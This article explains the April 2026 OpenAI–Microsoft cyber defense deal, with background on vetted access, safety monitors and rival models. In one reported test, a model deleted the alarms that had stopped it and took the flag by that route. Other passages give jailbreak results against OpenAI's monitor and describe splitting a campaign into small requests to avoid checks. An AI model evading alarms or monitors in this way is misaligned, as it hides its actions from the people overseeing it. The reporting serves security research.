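# OpenAI and Microsoft's 2026 cyber defense partnership: model access in exchange for protection

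## The two companies and dual-use security AI before 2026

On 23 April 2026 OpenAI said it would give Microsoft its most capable models for security work. Microsoft said that in return its cyber defense team would help protect OpenAI's models, its infrastructure and the two companies' shared customers. By then OpenAI's models were good enough at finding software flaws that the company was unwilling to give everyone the full capability. Microsoft was two and a half years into a company-wide effort to improve its security.

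### One request from two kinds of people

An online shop might have a mistake in the code behind its search box that sends whatever a visitor types straight to the shop's database, which runs it as a command. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break in or cause harm. A string of text that uses the flaw to make the database return the whole customer list is an exploit. If the shop's programmers change the code so that the database treats typed text only as text, they have written a patch, and the exploit stops working once the patch is running on the shop's servers. Some shops also hire outsiders to attack them and report what they find, which is called red teaming. Security workers call a flaw a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not yet know about it, because those people have had no days to respond.

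An AI model's ability to find software vulnerabilities is called dual-use because it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced its vetted-access program for defenders, includes the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A shop owner who enters this request with the shop's code wants flaws to patch, while a thief who has copied the code wants ways to break in. The correct answer is the same for both, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code. Follow-up requests don't distinguish the two very well either. An owner may reasonably ask for a working exploit to learn which of forty suspected flaws are real and urgent, and a red team can hardly do its job without one.

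A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which works rather well when the malice is plain. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model, OpenAI reported that the model refused every request in a curated set about malware. The shop's request is harder because either the owner or a thief could make it. A strict model turns away the owner along with the thief, who may have other tools, while a lax model helps them both. OpenAI conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". If the request doesn't show whether the user means harm, the developer can try to find out who is asking, and give people it trusts a model that refuses less.

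### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019, when it invested in what was then a research organization. It later hosted OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud computing business, and built them into its own products. On 28 October 2025 the two companies replaced the terms of their partnership. The negotiations took nearly a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI gives Microsoft 27% stake, completes for-profit shift* (2025). OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

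Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the new corporation on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which counts all convertible claims as if they had become stock. Excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake was 32.5 percent.

Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The license now also covered models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a milestone that OpenAI would declare and an independent expert panel would have to verify. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The same term applied to models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would most want to steal, did not count as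 research.

Microsoft's rights were to remain exclusive until AGI. Until then, Azure was also to remain the only cloud offering OpenAI's models through an API, the interface other companies' software uses to call a model. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Six months after this agreement, in late April 2026, the companies made the license non-exclusive, four days after the security announcement (Microsoft, 2026).

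Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its hosting of OpenAI on Azure probably matter more to a security partnership than the detailed contract terms. A serious breach of Azure could spread to OpenAI, and a theft of OpenAI's weights would damage a company of which Microsoft owns more than a quarter. Yet in their October statement, the companies did not promise to defend each other against attack. They also did not say whether Microsoft's license covered versions of the models trained to refuse fewer security requests.

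### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's own security had been under strain for some time when its president, Brad Smith, announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) on 2 November 2023. His announcement, *A new world of security* (2023), cited the growing "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks. Microsoft estimated that attempted ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, had more than tripled since September 2022. It also estimated that 40 percent of attacks by states over the previous two years had targeted critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

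Smith said little about Microsoft's own security problems. He mentioned attacks that summer on cloud services, "including at Microsoft", but named no particular breach. The best-known breach had come to light in July 2023. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, which let them read email at about 25 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Later that month, Senator Ron Wyden asked federal agencies to hold Microsoft responsible for what he considered negligent security. One of the initiative's engineering commitments was closely relevant to the breach, though Smith did not present the initiative as a response to the breach or to Wyden. Microsoft would move to a new, automated key management system designed to keep keys out of reach even if the processes around them were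 compromised.

That commitment was in the second of the initiative's three parts, on how Microsoft builds software. Microsoft would check its code continuously against new patterns of attack, partly with AI tools, and over the next year it would make multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) the default for more customers. It also planned to halve the time it took to mitigate vulnerabilities in its cloud, but Smith gave neither a starting figure nor a deadline, so an outsider would have had trouble checking whether it had succeeded. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Secure Future Initiative Aims To Address Cybersecurity Problems* (2023) presented these plans as a continuation of Trustworthy Computing, the security drive Microsoft began in 2002.

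The first part concerned AI for defense. Microsoft received more than 65 trillion signals a day from devices and services, far more than people could read, and wanted AI to pick out the attacks. It was also building Security Copilot, an assistant that combines a large language model with Microsoft's threat intelligence, partly to offset a worldwide shortage of more than three million security workers. In the third part, which was diplomatic, Smith asked governments to promise not to plant vulnerabilities in the networks of critical infrastructure providers, and to recognize cloud services as critical infrastructure.

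When Microsoft offered in 2026 to help protect OpenAI, it could see more attacks in progress than almost any other organization, but it had also recently lost control of a key to its own cloud. Both facts are relevant to the value of the offer.

### What a "High" rating triggers

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities date from December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April and was in force through 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

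OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The much higher Critical level covers a model that, with the right tools, could find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also covers a model that could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI undertook to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

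A High rating does not stop a release. It obliges OpenAI to do several things:

- protect the model itself with stronger security controls, such as strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits
- put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model externally
- put safeguards against the model's own misbehavior in place before using it internally on a large scale
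- contribute to better policies and tools for cyber defense

OpenAI can defend its misuse safeguards with one or more of three claims. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and resists attempts to trick it. The second is that monitoring would catch abusers before they did too much damage. The third is that the people who have access will not misuse it, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access" and would support with identity checks, established customer relationships and different limits for different users. OpenAI had therefore written down the idea behind the 2026 program almost ten months before the program began.

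OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. The policy is self-imposed, and the people who apply it also have a commercial interest in selling models.

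One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyber vague. It objected to the word "automating" because AI might make human hackers enormously more effective long before it automated anything, which would be frightening too. The wording leaves some room for this, since OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and does not rule out others. OpenAI went further to meet the objection in December 2025, when *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) included in High models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a good deal easier than automating them. The same critique also argued that this sort of misuse was relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer would probably notice small abuses before large ones and could then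 withdraw the model. That argument depends heavily on how much of its customers' activity the developer can see.

### From 27 to 76 percent

Security people have long trained on capture-the-flag puzzles. The organizers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or server, and the player has to break in to read it. GPT-5 solved 27 percent of OpenAI's puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 percent in November, the company reported.

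For the November test, OpenAI used published, professional-level puzzles that each required chaining at least two exploitation steps. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI ran every puzzle 16 times and scored the results by "pass@12", which counts a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. This measure suits attackers who can fail repeatedly without being noticed, but it overstates how well the model would do for other attackers.

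Much of the gain seems to have come from the model's ability to work on a task for longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained for "compaction", which lets it continue a task after filling its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Hacking produces a lot of text, most of it from dead ends, and OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows. Results from simulated break-ins across small computer networks were consistent with this. The new model completed all four scenarios that OpenAI had listed GPT-5 as failing, but it failed a newer one that required it to work through an unstable connection to an intermediate machine.

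Irregular, an outside testing company, got a different picture. On its challenges GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did about as well as GPT-5 or slightly worse:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (18) | 17 solved | 17 solved |
| Medium (17) | 11 solved | 9 solved |
| Hard (6) | 1 solved | 0 solved |

Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, which may account for most of the disagreement. If it does, the near-tripling on OpenAI's puzzles reflects persistence more than new hacking skill. The gain would still matter to defenders, because real attackers can let a model run for as long as they like.

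OpenAI did not rate the model High. Capture-the-flag puzzles have scripted solutions and leave out much of what a real campaign demands, such as deceiving employees and adapting when defenders respond. The simulated networks had no active defenders. In a third test, the model was too inconsistent at breaking into real web applications on the first attempt. The Safety Advisory Group accepted this reasoning but told OpenAI's leaders to make the tests harder and speed up work on cyber safeguards.

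The scores were soon out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached Critical. By then it was already rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 10 December 2025, when High was still the next level in view, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach it. The company was already testing Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, with a limited group of users. It also said it would "soon" offer people working in cyber defense tiered access to stronger capabilities, but admitted it had not yet worked out which capabilities to give everyone and which to restrict.

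## February to mid-April 2026: OpenAI sets up vetted access

OpenAI first tried vetted access in a small pilot, announced on 18 December 2025 in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). The pilot was invitation-only, for organizations that do security work and professionals with a record of reporting flaws responsibly. As an example of the work it wanted to make easier, OpenAI described how Andrew MacPherson, an engineer at the company Privy, had used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to try to reproduce a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Asking the model to find the flaw didn't work. He then had it set up a test copy of the software and bombard it with malformed input, which within a week led him to vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. He reported them to React's developers.

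### A High rating without proof

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time applied the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for High cyber capability. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The model was also the first OpenAI had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities, according to the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

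The rating was based on three kinds of test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all of them. On capture-the-flag puzzles, OpenAI's safety report showed no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex, although the launch post listed a ten-point gain on what appear to be similar puzzles. When breaking into real web applications in a test environment, the new model succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. It improved most on simulated break-ins across small networks, where a scenario counted as completed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

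In one of those scenarios, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from collecting the flag. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms, deleted them and took the flag. OpenAI had not intended this route. After the company closed it, the model kept trying similar things without success.

Irregular, the outside testing company, again got less dramatic results. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86 percent to 68) but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 percent to 75). The general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than both models on both kinds of test. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning and recovery from mistakes. OpenAI considers success on its three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so "precautionary"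 seems a fair word for what it did.

The framework also requires safeguards against a High model's own misbehavior, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, if this was true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that since January had required large AI developers to follow their own published safety policies. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

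OpenAI also said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its defense therefore depended on the model lacking a capability that OpenAI could not measure well. The complaint did not concern misuse by customers, which OpenAI had built fairly elaborate safeguards against.

### One request, several checks

OpenAI sorts cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.3-Codex by risk. "Low risk dual use" covers ordinary and educational security questions. "High risk dual use" covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated vulnerability research. If a programmer at an online shop asks for a working exploit against the shop's own checkout page, the request probably belongs in this category. "Harmful actions" include stealing passwords or data from someone else's systems.

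GPT-5.3-Codex's response to a request depends first on its training. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, refuse harmful ones, and "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use ones, which means giving as much help as it can while leaving out the risky details. A programmer asking about a flaw might get an explanation and a patch, but no exploit.

An automated monitor also reads the conversation. A fast classifier decides whether the subject is cybersecurity at all, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90 percent of such content. If the answer is yes, a slower model reasons about which risk category the request or the reply belongs to. OpenAI accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges, and its test results show the price:

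| Slower monitor, on deliberately hard examples | User requests | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky content it caught | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 37.1% | 24.1% |

These examples included borderline cases and tricks that had worked against an earlier version of the monitor, so the rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. The rates still make it likely that the monitor would flag many honest programmers.

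When that happened, OpenAI could send the request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Repeated alarms counted against the account and could lead to a review by a human expert, then to a warning, restricted capabilities or a ban. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also held back the API version at launch, which kept customers from automating the model on a large scale.

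Some users resented the rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user accused the company of taking back access because of "false triggers about cybersecurity". According to a notice quoted in the thread, OpenAI's coding tools would get notifications telling people when they were being rerouted. Apparently some had been getting the weaker model without being told, though the thread isn't enough to establish how many.

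OpenAI dropped the rerouting in March, when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it also treated as High. From then on, it blocked individual high-risk messages from customers who had not joined the vetted program and had Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests and outputs. Without those records, it could hardly investigate a conversation later. Where it did keep records, it continued to monitor use and took action against abusive accounts afterwards.

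### What verification changed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, anyone who was logged in and had access to the model got its cyber capabilities by default. People who frequently made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify their identity to keep those capabilities, and TAC was their way to stop the safeguards from interfering with their work.

Individuals could verify their identity on a ChatGPT web page. Willison's blog note *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), named after a later OpenAI announcement, describes the check as a photo of a government ID, processed by the company Persona. Companies applied through their OpenAI account representative and could get access for a whole team, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Researchers who needed a more capable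 or less restricted model than the public one could ask to join a separate, invitation-only program.

Approved users could do penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), take malware apart to see how it works, and study ways of evading detection. They were still not allowed to steal data, spread malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI continued to monitor them and could remove them.

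A government ID gives OpenAI a named person to hold responsible and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban, but it doesn't prove that the programmer has any right to attack the shop's checkout page. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user might pass the vetting anyway, or that its verification vendor might fail. Identity checks would also do little about another risk OpenAI described, which it called "under-studied". An attacker could break a campaign into many small, low-risk requests and never reach the point where OpenAI asks who they are.

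OpenAI hired people to attack the monitor before the launch. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get many kinds of forbidden content out of a model or past its safeguards. They found six that worked on all the test requests and 14 that worked on most. In another 2,151 hours of testing, they documented 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed hardening but that bypassing it took a lot of effort.

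The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got through considerably faster, developing a single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries, the message succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI was counting on its account monitoring to notice people who behave like that, and somebody who fails dozens of times in a row probably would attract attention. But ten hours of skilled work is a small obstacle for the states and organized criminals capable of the severe harm the framework addresses. OpenAI observed that the more skilled of its hired teams succeeded sooner, while the less skilled ones reported no universal jailbreaks.

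### GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for the people it had vetted. The model had further training for security work and what *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls a lower "refusal boundary". Our programmer at the online shop would presumably have been more likely to get the exploit from it. OpenAI did not say how much less often the model refused.

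GPT-5.4-Cyber could also look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled programs when the user didn't have the source code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Software companies often ship only the compiled version, and malware writers rarely share their source code. Working out what a compiled program does is called reverse engineering, and it takes skill and a lot of patience. A model that can do this is valuable to nearly every company, because nearly all of them depend on other people's software, and it is equally valuable to attackers, who usually don't have the source code either.

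OpenAI added tiers to TAC to control who got GPT-5.4-Cyber. Customers who passed the basic check received existing models with fewer restrictions on dual-use work. Customers who were willing to prove they were cyber defenders could apply for higher tiers, and only the highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI first gave the new model to a limited group of security vendors, organizations and researchers. It said it was expanding TAC as a whole to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

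OpenAI also warned that access to permissive models might come with limits where it could not see how customers used them, such as under Zero Data Retention. DIGIT reported that some participants might have to give up that protection. This could deter a bank or a security company whose requests describe its own weaknesses. OpenAI was especially cautious about developers who reached its models through third-party platforms, because it might know little about the user, the setting or the purpose of a request. It named no platform, but Microsoft's Azure seems to fit the description.

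### Who decides who gets to defend themselves

OpenAI based the program on three principles. "Democratized access" meant making the tools as widely available as possible, while using objective criteria such as identity checks to decide who could use the more advanced ones. "Iterative deployment" meant releasing models carefully and adjusting the safeguards as the company learned. "Ecosystem resilience" meant supporting other defenders through grants, contributions to open-source security, and tools such as Codex Security, the product line that began with Aardvark. The company said Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

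OpenAI based the first principle on the argument that, since cyber capabilities are dual-use, "risk isn't defined by the model alone". Risk also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and how much access the user has. OpenAI added that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

The argument is a good one against refusing everybody, but it is less clear that OpenAI had avoided the centralized decisions it objected to. Software could check an ID, but somebody at OpenAI still had to choose which vendors and researchers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, using criteria the company wrote. OpenAI hoped to automate more of this over time. The model's capability also still matters, since a stolen account does more damage with a more capable model. OpenAI seemed to agree, because it judged its existing safeguards sufficient for broad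 releases of general models but wanted tighter controls on the permissive ones.

On 16 April, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organizations that had signed up to support the program. Eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. Most of the others sold security products, networking equipment or computing infrastructure, including Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft was not on the list. OpenAI did not say which of the 17 would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber. It had, however, given the model to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

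A list headed by banks fits a little awkwardly with democratized access, but OpenAI meant its funding to reach further. In February it had committed $10 million in API credits, which pay for the use of its models, to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Its earlier grant program, begun in 2023, had been worth $1 million. The first recipients of the credits were Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of third-party software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which pair AI models with vulnerability researchers.

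### Anthropic's narrower circle

On 7 April, a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The announcement was part of *Project Glasswing* (2026), a joint effort to secure important software. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and five companies that also appeared on OpenAI's list nine days later. Microsoft was also a partner, so it was working with Anthropic on AI for cyber defense before it had announced any comparable arrangement with OpenAI.

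Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, ten times OpenAI's commitment, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could reach the model through several cloud services, including Microsoft's. Anthropic's approach differed from OpenAI's mainly in who could apply. Anthropic selected organizations responsible for widely used software and gave them its strongest model, while OpenAI invited any individual defender to apply for verification and kept its most permissive model for the upper tiers. GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos Preview both began with small groups, though, so the two approaches differed less in practice in April.

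According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model had also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

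The developers had patched these examples by the time Anthropic described them. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known, because revealing the details before a fix would have helped attackers. So in April, outsiders had to take the total largely on trust. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that it was adding about 150 organizations.

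An early outside test supported the claim that Mythos was better than its rivals, though its lead was small on single tasks and larger in a long simulated attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored in a similar range on single tasks. The simulated attack, on a company network, required 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

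The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, modeled on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

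### An uninvited group

People Anthropic had not approved also gained access to Mythos. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had guessed where to find the model online, partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web reported that members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

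The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The group's members seem to have been mainly curious about unreleased models, and they needed only a contractor's access and a good guess. A foreign intelligence service could have got in the same way and would have had no reason to show a journalist. Choosing trustworthy partners does little to prevent this sort of breach, since the group was never among the partners. OpenAI was beginning to give GPT-5.4-Cyber to outside vendors that same month, and it needed to protect the model from people who would never apply for access.

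## 23 April 2026: what OpenAI and Microsoft promised each other

On Thursday 23 April, two days after Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using Mythos, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a cyber defense partnership in short posts on X and LinkedIn. OpenAI would give Microsoft its "most cyber-capable" models through Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC). Microsoft's cyber defense team would help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure, as well as the two companies' joint customers.

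OpenAI's stated reason was that AI's progress in cybersecurity "raises the bar for everyone", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. The companies also pointed to Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative. Windows Report's *Microsoft and OpenAI Expand Partnership to Boost AI Cybersecurity* reported that the two companies planned to work with others to protect open-source and business software, but that details were "still limited".

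### The wording of the exchange

The access reportedly went to the office of Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's chief information security officer. His job is to protect Microsoft's own systems, so the company probably meant to use the models on its own code and networks first. Azure customers would benefit indirectly if Microsoft found and fixed flaws in Azure before attackers exploited them.

Microsoft's side of the exchange is broader. Protecting the models mostly means preventing theft of the weights, though it could also include detecting people who misuse the models. Protecting the infrastructure means defending the computers, networks and staff accounts that OpenAI depends on. The joint customers are presumably organizations that buy from both companies or use OpenAI's models through Azure, and Microsoft already had commercial reasons to protect them.

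Microsoft promised only to "help", which leaves OpenAI in charge of its own security, and Microsoft could keep that promise with a handful of people. The Decoder made the promise sound much bigger when it wrote that Microsoft was putting its "entire cybersecurity team" behind the job. Neither company used the word "entire", and a commitment that large would have given Microsoft's other customers reason to worry about their own protection. Windows Report wrote more cautiously that Microsoft would use "its security teams to help protect" OpenAI. The Decoder also called TAC new, although OpenAI had been running it since February.

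### Which models OpenAI could have meant

OpenAI did not name the models. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the variant that refuses fewer security requests, was nine days old and in limited release. GPT-5.5, a more capable general model, came out on the day of the announcement, and vetted defenders could use it through TAC from the start.

GPT-5.5 was clearly the better hacker of the two generations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, includes results from OpenAI, the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute:

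| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated network break-ins, completed at least once in 16 attempts | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, number solved | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success rate | 9% | 26% |
| AI Security Institute's expert tasks, solved within five attempts | 71.4% | 90.5% |

The institute's margins of error overlap, but all the results point the same way. These results are for the ordinary GPT-5.4, however, and OpenAI gave no scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber when it announced that model.

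Another OpenAI test is closer to what Microsoft would want a model for. OpenAI set GPT-5.5 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used and well-defended software, including browsers, and let it follow many leads in parallel over several days. The model found ways to crash the software and traced their causes. In its best runs, it gained some control over what a program read from or wrote to memory, which is often a step toward a break-in, but it never built a complete working exploit. OpenAI blamed this mainly on the model's poor judgment about which leads to pursue seriously.

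That weakness would matter less at Microsoft than in most places, because its engineers know their own code and could tell the model which crashes to pursue. They also don't always need a finished exploit to write a patch.

A third candidate, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was not yet available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 30 April that its rollout would start "in the next few days", as quoted in Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). The limited preview began on 7 May. OpenAI had run a test before then, and Microsoft may have taken part, but neither company has said so.

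"Most capable" would be an odd description of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. So on 23 April, OpenAI's most capable model was probably not its most permissive one. Microsoft most likely got GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, perhaps GPT-5.4-Cyber as well, and an expectation of later models. The wording is vague enough to cover all of these.

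### What Microsoft's license did not settle

Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon in late February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own relationship had not changed. They wrote that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license and access" to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products. This was still true on 23 April, which raises the question of what more OpenAI could give Microsoft.

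A license gives Microsoft legal permission to run a model on its own computers, sell access to it and build it into products such as Copilot. Whether the model answers a particular security question still depends on how OpenAI trained it and on any monitoring of the conversation, so GPT-5.5 can refuse to write an exploit for Microsoft even if Microsoft holds every right to the model.

This became a more serious obstacle for defenders with GPT-5.5. OpenAI set its monitor to block anyone outside TAC from using AI agents for large-scale vulnerability research or building exploits that chain several flaws. OpenAI thought both could considerably speed up defenders' work, but that only vetted users should have them for now. Few companies have more use for large-scale vulnerability research than Microsoft, given how much code it maintains.

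In May, OpenAI published an example that shows what vetting changes. A user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, the website-building toolkit, along with written documentation:

- Ordinary GPT-5.5 flags the request or refuses it, and may offer safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs an affected version.
- GPT-5.5 with TAC writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on and the documentation. When the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, it declines.
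- GPT-5.5-Cyber, given the same follow-up request, builds a tool for running the exploit against live websites. It tries the tool on the vulnerable test server and reports what it recovered there.

The first two are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI relaxes the monitor for people it has vetted. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a separately trained variant, so a company without a copy of it can't get the same behavior by switching off a monitor.

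How this applied to Microsoft depends on where it ran the models. If Tsyganskiy's staff used OpenAI's own service, the same monitor would have applied to them as to everyone else, and TAC would have relaxed it for them. If Microsoft ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers under the license, it may have been able to do without OpenAI's monitor, but it would still have needed a permissive variant to avoid the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model.

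Microsoft's license might well have covered such a variant too, since "models and products" is a broad phrase and GPT-5.4-Cyber is a model. But the companies have not published the contract, and a right to a model doesn't determine when OpenAI must provide it or on what conditions. The deal therefore probably added practical access more than new legal rights. That access is still useful to a security team, because a model that refuses requests in the middle of an investigation can waste a good deal of time.

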